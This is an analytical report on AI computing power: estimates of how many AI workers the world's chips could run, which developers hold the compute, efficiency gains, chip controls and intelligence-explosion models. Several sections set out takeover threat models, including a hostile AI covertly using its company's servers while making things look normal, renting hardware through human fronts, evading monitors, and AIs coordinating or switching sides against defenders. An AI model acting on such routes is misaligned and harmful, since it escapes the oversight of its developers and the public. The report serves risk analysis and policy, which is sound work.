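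Two months later, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It compared how much text the models produced with how much a person thinks. OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100e to run models. Epoch AI used that figure and data on ChatGPT's use to estimate that the models produced 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing the models' daily output by that number gives 80 million workers.

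That division treats a token from GPT-5 as equal in value to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on each. By that measure, the same output matched the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. The estimate of 7 million combines both methods.

The figures for August and October are hard to reconcile. If 200,000 instances produced 19 trillion tokens a day, each must have averaged about 1,100 tokens a second. Either each instance was serving many users at once, or at least one of the estimates is far off.

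The newest count, by Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, covers the whole world. They started from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027, then calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips it would supply and how many agents those chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once with the best current models, or billions with efficient open ones. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could hold back some of this capacity.

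Epoch AI's sales data suggest there will be 90 to 160 million H100e by the end of 2027, so each H100e would run roughly 0.25 to 1.5 agents. At that ratio, the 40 to 60 million H100e sold by late 2026 could run roughly 15 to 70 million agents. The lower half of that range is more likely, because older chips are less suited to running agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, supplied about 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents in mid-2026 but only half of its peak arithmetic capacity. A company with mostly new chips can therefore run more agents than its H100e total suggests.

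### How many human-equivalents the world's chips could run

Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level AI will need, so we can't tell from counts of today's agents how many human-level AIs the same chips could run. The table uses three possible figures to estimate how many could run on all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and on 50 million H100e, the middle of the range for late 2026.

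| Running compute for one human-equivalent | 20 million H100e | 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 200 million | 500 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 20 million | 50 million |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Karnofsky assumed 10^14, Cotra's central estimate was about 10^15, and the median in Grace's collection was 10^18. All the totals assume that every chip runs at peak speed and does nothing else. At 5 to 30 percent of peak, the 200 million in the first row falls to between 10 and 60 million.

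The totals differ by a factor of 10,000 partly because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a program would have to reproduce. If running one brain takes 10^25 FLOP/s, the highest estimate Grace found, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together run only 1/500 of a brain.

Starting from the brain at all also makes a difference. When Epoch AI divided OpenAI's running compute by 10^15 FLOP/s instead of counting tokens, it got about 100,000 workers, not 7 million. (The article calls this a 500-fold difference, but its own numbers give about 70.)

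The number of tokens an AI needs to match a person also varies from task to task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. On the hour-long software tasks, it used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinks in an hour. It could not do some other tasks however many tokens it used, so for those no amount of computing power made one human-equivalent.

The rows of the table therefore shouldn't get equal weight. Existing models do a good deal of skilled work on far less than 10^14 FLOP/s, which makes 10^18 look much too high for an AI that works at a computer. The skills they lack might still take a lot of computing power. If a human-level AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s or less, the chips sold by late 2026 could run at least a few million copies even at 5 percent of their peak speed, and probably tens of millions.

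### Whether many copies make a workforce

Karnofsky's argument has held up better on hardware than on ability. Epoch AI warned that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because GPT-5 could not do everything those jobs involve. A year later, the best models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees when tested on Epoch's own work. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded that AI could "not yet" automate AI research. Running millions more copies of a model is unlikely to help if the model can't do one of the steps a plan requires.

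Human workers may also be a poor unit of measurement. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* (2026), an essay that tries to convert AI's output into human working days, says the two may not match well. Future work might go to specialised systems that do one task extremely well, and counting completed tasks might be more informative than counting workers. For example, an AI that can find security holes in thousands of programs a day but can't manage a project for a month is worth far more than one person for some purposes and less than one for others.

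Copies of one model also share its blind spots. They have the same parameters, so a mistake one copy makes on a problem is likely to recur in many others. Giving them different instructions adds some variety, but less than a million people with different educations and careers would have. Having copies check each other's work may not solve this, since in Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Shared blind spots could also help defenders, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool most of them. But copies can also share what they learn, and Epoch AI expects that millions working at once could pick up missing skills very quickly this way.

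Extra copies of even a flawless researcher are less useful than the first. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares factories with laboratories. Doubling everything that goes into a factory can at least double its output, because a second factory can make the same goods again. A research team that doubles in size might not produce twice as much, because a second copy of the same discovery is nearly worthless. A forum post about the argument, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that it applies to runaway technological progress and not to growth from robots that take over physical work.

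A takeover would probably involve both kinds of work. Searching millions of servers for weaknesses, talking to millions of people and operating a large number of machines are easy to divide among copies. Inventing a new weapon is harder to divide because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so a thousand copies at 50 times human speed may be more useful for it than a million at human speed.

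People or copies would also have to organise this work. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, so nobody has run an organisation of 300 million. Copies might find it easier than people do. One reader of Grace's essay suggested that they could test different ways of working together and then copy the best one to everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies already run groups of agents in parallel when they want the best results whatever the price.

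Those agents cooperate because their operators set them up that way. Working together against the operators would be harder, since most copies work on separate tasks for separate customers and have no easy way to contact each other. Karnofsky thinks they would find a way, perhaps by opening email accounts. When asked whether AIs would share goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people, he said there was no clear answer, but he thought both were reasonably likely if developers trained the AIs in very similar ways.

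He needs that assumption most when he answers people who expect AIs belonging to different companies and governments to balance each other's power. He replies that this balance would not protect humanity if the AIs all joined the same side, because the outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compared with those of humans. If a large share of the AIs kept working for people, they would add to the defenders' numbers.

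## The view that the share of the world's computing power decides

Counting one side's AIs can't show who would win if the other side has AIs too. Barak's argument that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence depends on this point. If a hostile AI tried to break into power stations, other AIs would already have searched the same software for holes and repaired many of them. If it tried to get rich by trading shares, it would be trading against banks' AIs. In contests like these, doubling its chips would not help an AI whose opponents had also doubled theirs.

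Suppose a hostile AI controls a million H100e and never gets more. That was 5 percent of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, is about 2 percent of the 50 million H100e sold by late 2026, and would be 0.3 percent of the 350 million that might exist in 2030. The million chips would be at least as dangerous in 2030 as in 2025 to people with no AI of their own. But defenders who used all the other chips would have had 19 times as much computing power as the AI in 2025, and would have about 350 times as much in 2030.

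Shares also matter because chips are scarce, and a chip that one developer is using is not available to another. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares computing power to oil in the Second World War, which the Allies had in plenty while Germany and Japan ran short. IAPS argues that chips remain important even as programs improve. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a model that matched GPT-4 and cost about a tenth as much to train, but IAPS says developers respond to such savings by training larger models and serving more customers rather than buying fewer chips. A method that every developer can copy therefore makes all of them more capable without changing their shares.

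John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution has argued that a chip shortage can help, because American restrictions pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. IAPS accepts that the restrictions had this effect, but argues that if having fewer chips were an overall advantage, companies would be selling theirs instead of spending heavily on more.

### Who uses the chips and who owns them

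Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In September it published figures for each of the five developers with the most computing power, whose combined share was probably under half. The last column of the table compares each figure with the 12 to 16 million H100e that were probably running.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of running chips |
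|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11 to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10 to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7 to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6 to 8% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 to 5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38 to 51% |

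If only 12 million H100e were running, the five may therefore have used slightly more than half of them. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, but Epoch AI believes these five had the most computing power in the world.

Much of the rest does work that has little to do with chatbots or agents. Google and Meta run large AI systems that choose which posts and adverts people see, and other companies use chips for video, biology and robotics. Smaller developers and people who run freely downloadable models probably use much of what remains.

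A list of chip owners looks quite different. Google comes first with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the company that rents them out. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and DeepMind shares the other half with Google's own products.

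Competitors also rent computing power from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e.

The company that uses a set of chips decides which programs run on them, but the company that owns them can cut their electricity. If an OpenAI model got out of control and OpenAI's staff couldn't stop it, Microsoft and Oracle could shut down much of the hardware it ran on. The share of computing power a developer uses is therefore a better guide than the share it owns to what its AI could do before anybody reacted. Ownership shows how few companies would have to act to stop it.

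The United States has more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its share is growing, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). China's share depends on what one counts. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. IAPS gives China 15 percent, but counts only AI supercomputers. Dean put Chinese use at 14 percent at the end of 2024, including chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore that he thinks Chinese companies were using.

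### How fast the leaders are gaining

OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock of chips tripled. Epoch AI uses these rates to illustrate how quickly the leading companies could come to dominate. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power between them and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples, their share rises by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80 percent within five.

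This illustration starts from the top of Epoch AI's range of 15 to 20 percent for the two companies. If they started from 15 percent, their share would be about 63 percent after five years. They would also have to keep outgrowing an industry in which they were already the main customers.

Dean forecast a similar trend for the AI 2027 scenario, using OpenAI as a stand-in for the leading company. His figures are shares of all available chips, ignoring installation time. They should therefore be compared with shares of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, which are smaller for every developer than the shares in the table above.

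| Developer | Dean, end of 2024 | Epoch AI's data, end of 2025 | Dean's forecast, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Google's advanced AI work | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Meta's advanced AI work | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| All five | 21% | 31% | 65% |

Growing at a steady rate from 21 to 65 percent in three years would mean reaching 31 percent after one year, so the forecast was on track. The xAI figure now looks doubtful because Dean assumed the company would use all its own chips.

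Figures for the end of 2026 have to be estimated from separate sources. If OpenAI and Anthropic each quadrupled their computing power during the year, as Epoch AI expected in May, OpenAI now has about 7 million H100e and Anthropic about 5 million. Together they would have 20 to 29 percent of the 40 to 60 million sold, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. OpenAI alone would have 12 to 17 percent. Dean forecast that the leading company would have 14 percent at this point.

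Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to pull ahead sooner. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), he estimated that they were taking about 30 percent of the computing power added in 2026 and would take 40 to 50 percent in 2027. He thinks they will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028, because they earn more from each chip than anyone else and can outbid other buyers. A megawatt of computing power costs about $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

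His dates are possible but would be hard to meet. If the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 125 million a year later, the middle of the likely ranges, the purchases he describes would give the two companies about 24 percent of the total and then 37 percent. To pass half by the end of 2028, they would have to take around 60 percent of all the chips added that year.

Patel himself names several things that could prevent this. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to part with so much hardware. The price of computing power might have to double or triple before other users gave theirs up. Developers that hold back their best models for safety reasons, as both companies have done, earn less, so they can't bid as much.

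Patel and his interviewer also discussed whether the two companies could reach a combined 100 GW by the end of 2028, which Patel called very aggressive. The IEA expects the whole world to add less than that, 90 GW, for AI by 2030. OpenAI plans for 30 GW by 2030, according to a memo described by Tangermann in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. Tangermann also reports that roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States face delays or cancellation.

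Other buyers are spending more as well. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the big cloud and internet companies were increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year. Understanding AI calculates that their spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 118 percent higher than a year earlier. Some of that money pays for chips that OpenAI and Anthropic will rent, but faster growth in total spending makes it harder for any two companies to increase their share.

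### Weighing share by efficiency

A developer with better programs gets more out of each chip, so its share of the hardware understates its strength. A simple model, made up for this report as an illustration, puts the two together. Let s be an AI's share of the world's computing power, and let e be its efficiency advantage, the number of times more useful work it gets from each chip than everyone else does. The AI's hardware then counts for es and everyone else's for 1 − s, so its effective share is

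es ÷ (es + 1 − s)

The two sides are equal when es = 1 − s, which means that s = 1 ÷ (1 + e).

| Efficiency advantage (e) | Share needed for parity | Effective share with 1% of chips | With 10% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9% | 53% | 71% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50% | 92% | 96% |

An AI with no advantage needs half the world's chips to match everyone else. With a tenfold advantage, the share OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have been enough. With a hundredfold advantage, 1 percent would be enough. In late 2026 that is about 500,000 H100 equivalents, less than xAI was using a year earlier.

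The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so the result stays the same if everybody's hardware grows tenfold. Someone who thinks the share of computing power decides the outcome should therefore worry more about who is buying the chips, and whether one developer could get far ahead in software, than about the industry's rapid growth.

The leading companies seem close together so far. AI 2027's scenario put the other American companies three to nine months behind the first, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the actual gap at the end of 2025 at no more than two months. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed for their treaty, a two-month lead makes each chip only 1.2 times as effective, and a nine-month lead about 2.3 times. Parity with the rest of the world would then take 45 percent of the world's chips with a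 two-month lead, or 30 percent with a nine-month lead. An AI that could rapidly improve its own programs might open a much wider gap.

The model assumes linear returns, so twice the computing power is worth twice as much in a struggle. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo expects returns to scale to be "pretty strong", so that small developers will have trouble competing with giant data centres. Trammell, by contrast, argues that research teams gain less and less from extra members, which suggests diminishing returns to scale.

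An AI with a small share of the world's computing power is better off if returns to computing power diminish than if they increase. With 10 percent of the chips and no efficiency advantage, it would face opponents nine times as strong if strength grows in proportion to computing power, 81 times as strong if it grows with the square, and three times as strong if it grows with the square root. The shares needed for parity are the same in all three cases, because two sides that are equal in one case are equal in the others.

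The assumption that everyone else unites is less realistic. Companies that compete for customers and governments that distrust each other will not pool their chips at the first sign of trouble, and many of those chips will be in use for other work, such as selecting adverts. If only a tenth of the remaining hardware takes part in the defence, an AI with no efficiency advantage reaches parity at 9.1 percent. Against a united world, it would need a tenfold efficiency advantage to reach parity with that share, so disagreement among the defenders could help an AI as much as a large improvement in its software.

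Owners could reassign their chips in an emergency, but they would need a capable model to run on them. A company that uses its chips to rank videos may not have one, so it would have to get a copy from one of the few developers that do, possibly the one whose AI caused the emergency.

Chips also differ in ways that H100e don't measure. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents but only half of its arithmetic capacity. Someone who controlled all of them would therefore have had the equivalent of a 2.7-fold efficiency advantage over the owners of all the other chips, even without better software. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Google's TPU v7 provided another 14 percent of the capacity for agents, which left about 13 percent for all other chips.

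An AI with as much computing power as its human opponents could still lose, because people would have armies, factories and the switches on the power supply. It might also win with much less, since some attackers in history have won from a very small base.

### What an AI could direct to its own ends

An AI would control a smaller share of the world's computing power than its developer, because most of the developer's chips do work that staff or customers have chosen. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading company uses up to a fifth of the world's computing power, but the copies of its AI that do research run on only 6 percent of that, or about 1 percent of the world's total. To match everyone else with that share, the AI would have to use computing power 99 times as efficiently as they do. But the copies would also influence how the company uses another 35 percent of its chips,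 because they would design the experiments that run on them. If nobody understood those experiments well enough to check them, the AI could perhaps direct 6 to 8 percent of the world's computing power, and would then need to be 12 to 16 times as efficient.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs that found security holes in their company's servers could use the machines for themselves while making everything look normal. They could also send money to outside accounts and persuade people to rent servers for them. A human owner would then appear on the contract, so the authorities might not realise that an AI was in charge.

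The developer would have its own AIs watching for this. Dean expects about 4 percent of the leading company's chips to run monitors, which are models that need about a tenth as much computing power as the models they check and read roughly half of what those models take in and produce. Inside the company, AI researchers running on 6 percent of the chips would be up against monitors running on 4 percent, and the rest of the world's hardware would matter only if the monitors failed. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside leading developers could plausibly start small deployments without human knowledge or permission but could not make them highly robust, and it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

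An AI can also run on computing power outside its developer's share. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own chips. Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no operational control over such hardware and be unable to move it to other work. Copies of the model would still be running there, and if they could coordinate with copies elsewhere, the developer might find it hard to shut them all down. Counting this hardware would raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

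### Guarding the chips

If shares of computing power decide the outcome, governments have a strong reason to control who gets chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for such control on national security grounds. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat material for nuclear weapons. A terrorist group can't build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, however good its physicists are. Similarly, a group that steals a method or a model can do much less with it without powerful chips to run it on.

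Governments would therefore track who owns each advanced chip and where it is, and inspectors would check that it was still there. Manufacturers could add features that let a chip confirm its location and stop working if someone moved it without permission. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to make more chips at home, since a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off most of the supply.

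They also expect countries to threaten each other's AI projects. A country that raced to build superintelligence would endanger all the others, whether it lost control of the AI or used it to dominate them. Its rivals could respond by sabotaging the project, at first through spies and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The three hope that the threat alone would deter anyone from racing ahead, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. An attack on a leader's largest sites, which are hard to hide, would instantly reduce its share of the world's computing power.

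Chip smuggling matters much less on this view than on Byrnes's. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. A hundred thousand H100s were half a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025, which is too small a share to matter if shares decide the outcome, but by Byrnes's figures they could run a million human-level AIs. A government could therefore tolerate some smuggling if its aim were to keep its country's lead, but not if it feared what a single hidden AI could do.

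Chip controls also work better against outsiders than against an AI that a leading developer has trained. Such an AI already runs on chips whose owner has every permit and keeps them where the records say they are. The controls would make it harder for the AI to get more hardware elsewhere, but they would not reduce what it started with. By keeping chips away from foreign rivals, they could even increase the share of computing power held by the few American companies most likely to create a dangerous AI.

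### If AIs side with one another

The analysis so far has counted the world's other chips as defenders, but Karnofsky objects that the AIs running on them might join the attacker instead. In the model, a hostile AI with 10 percent of the world's chips and no efficiency advantage would reach parity if the AIs on 44 percent of the other chips changed sides. With a threefold efficiency advantage, 17 percent would be enough.

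A long period of good behaviour would not prove that the defenders were reliable either. Karnofsky compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together. There would probably be warning signs, but a population can go from peace to fighting quickly. AIs that meant to switch sides would have the same reason to wait, and until they switched, every estimate of each side's share of computing power would include them among the defenders.

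Concentration of computing power makes the objection stronger. When hundreds of companies use different models, a hostile AI has to win over many kinds of AI, each trained differently. If two developers came to use 80 percent of the world's computing power, as in Epoch AI's illustration, most of the potential defenders would be copies of a few models. One flaw in how a developer trained its model could then put 40 percent of the world's chips on the hostile AI's side at once, and the outcome would depend on the other developer's AI.

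Defenders could protect themselves by relying partly on older or simpler models that seem less likely to join a revolt, such as Dean's monitors. But weaker models get less useful work out of each chip. If the defenders' models did a third as much work as the attacker's on the same hardware, the attacker would need 25 percent of the world's chips for parity instead of 50.

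## Whether better software can take the place of hardware

One year of software progress makes AI roughly three times as efficient. Suppose a takeover with today's programs would need 10 million H100e. If efficiency triples each year, the same takeover would need about 370,000 H100e in three years. If it grows tenfold each year, the takeover would need 10,000. OpenAI passed both figures long ago. Better software also strengthens whichever developer has it first.

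Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect a better design to enormously reduce the computing power needed, while Cannell expects little reduction. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on further progress, but better programs would let the AIs he describes run more copies of themselves on the same machines. The defenders in Barak's argument are safer if new methods reach everybody at about the same time, and in much more danger if one developer keeps them to itself.

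### Cheaper chips and better programs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, or standard test, falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

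How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the subject and on how new the ability is. The cost falls 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

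Prices therefore reflect more than software quality. They also fall when chips get cheaper, and one reader of the article pointed out that investors cover much of AI companies' losses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves almost ninefold a year for everything else, including competition.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the effect of better software on the price of AI. They used only open models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so that changes in one developer's profit margin would matter less. Then they divided out the fall in hardware prices. The price of a given level of performance had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, with a wide 90 percent range of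 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

Estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for training falls are often similar. A 2024 analysis of 231 language models found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got a median of about tenfold a year by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less training. Their individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they call the method quite unreliable.

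The highest estimate is MIRI's, at about 60-fold a year. It tracks the smallest training run that has yet reached each level of ability, and combines the results for different levels using subjective weights. This measures how quickly followers catch up, and followers can copy published methods and train on text written by the models that got there first. A developer pursuing a new ability has no such help. The estimate is therefore more relevant to whether somebody could reproduce a dangerous AI on a small hidden cluster than to how much hardware the first one will need.

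Other evidence suggests that software has contributed less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. At 10^15 FLOP, a very small training run, the innovations tested gave a combined efficiency gain of about eightfold. Extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, the gain since 2012 was nearly 7,000-fold, but most of it came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 percent of that gain, measured in doublings.

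Software gains that did not depend on scale came to only about 2.6-fold in 11 years. Much of the apparently steady progress in software may therefore have come from a few inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too, until somebody found another invention as good as the transformer.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most of the best models' performance to hardware. Training compute for the most capable models of the day grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied. Shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of only 7.5, though they mattered more for smaller and cheaper models. The analysis omits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it misses one of the main recent advances.

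Epoch AI suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of this progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms, but warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold.

The best supported estimate is that better software alone has the same effect as tripling training compute each year, though anything from twofold to tenfold seems possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest models' training compute at about fivefold a year. If both figures are right, software accounts for about 40 percent of the combined growth, measured in doublings. Without larger training runs, AI would then keep improving at about 40 percent of its present pace, as long as software progress did not slow down.

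### From compute-centric forecasts to a software intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, set out an influential model of how hardware and software might drive AI past human ability. The model multiplies computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", so using ten times as many chips has the same effect as making programs ten times as efficient. As effective compute grows in the model, AI can do more of the work that people do, including designing chips and improving AI programs. AI's earnings also pay for more hardware, and both effects speed up further progress.

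Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all cognitive work to being able to do all of it. His model drew on Cotra's estimates of the training a human-level AI would need, so it shares their uncertainty about the brain.

Later work, including Davidson's own, has focused on whether progress could speed up without new chips. AI companies can run a better program on their existing machines almost at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. In a software intelligence explosion, AI takes over the work of improving AI programs, the improved programs do that work better, and progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware.

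The first stage of automating AI research has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Anthropic's models did 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They calculate that if AI could do the work of expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. But current models still fail at some of the work, including debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

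### When progress would accelerate

A huge research workforce might still make progress at a steady or falling rate, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists describe this balance with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the larger workforce just makes up for the harder problems, and efficiency keeps doubling at a constant rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

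How much sooner each doubling comes depends on r. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before at r = 1.2 and 28 percent less at r = 1.9, but 19 percent more at r = 0.8. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

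These estimates come from comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines several sources to estimate that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of the staff growth gives r = 1.07. This result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used.

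| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | r if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| MIRI's estimate for catching up | 60-fold | 4.8 |

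The lowest and highest rows probably don't describe an intelligence explosion. The lowest leaves out inventions like the transformer, which AI researchers would also look for, and the highest measures imitation. The rows in between are uncertain too, because researchers had more chips each year as well as more colleagues. If research effort grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, even a 3.2-fold annual gain in efficiency would put r slightly below 1.

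Tadepalli also objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. Models that do so imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the scientist who led the development of the first GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip, and finds that both must improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more of them.

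Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and come from different periods. More usefully, he finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains matters more than all his other inputs combined. He also leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could be the biggest obstacle.

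*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close present AI is to the point where progress would accelerate without additional people or chips. To reach that point, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents came into use. The gain has been rising lately, so the present shortfall is weak evidence about the next few years.

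An acceleration could also stop soon after it started. Some of the easiest programs for AI to improve are those that control how a chip does its arithmetic, because a quick test shows whether a change worked. But if such a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI makes rapid gains of this kind and then has to wait for progress on something harder.

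They also point out that AI might become far better at AI research without improving as much at other work. That would limit how much an intelligence explosion could help a takeover. An AI that is excellent at training models might still be poor at running a factory or keeping a conspiracy together, and it may need slow experience in the world to learn those things.

### The limit from experiments

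If testing an idea takes a lot of computing power, a company with a billion brilliant researchers and a fixed number of chips may just end up with a long list of ideas waiting to be tested.

Economists often represent this problem with a constant-elasticity production function. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, L the amount of thinking by people and AIs, and Y the speed of software progress. Giving the two inputs equal weight, the formula is

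Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the half that comes from K. With today's K, L and Y all set to 1, Y can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so unlimited AI labour could at most double the speed of research. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32.

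| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
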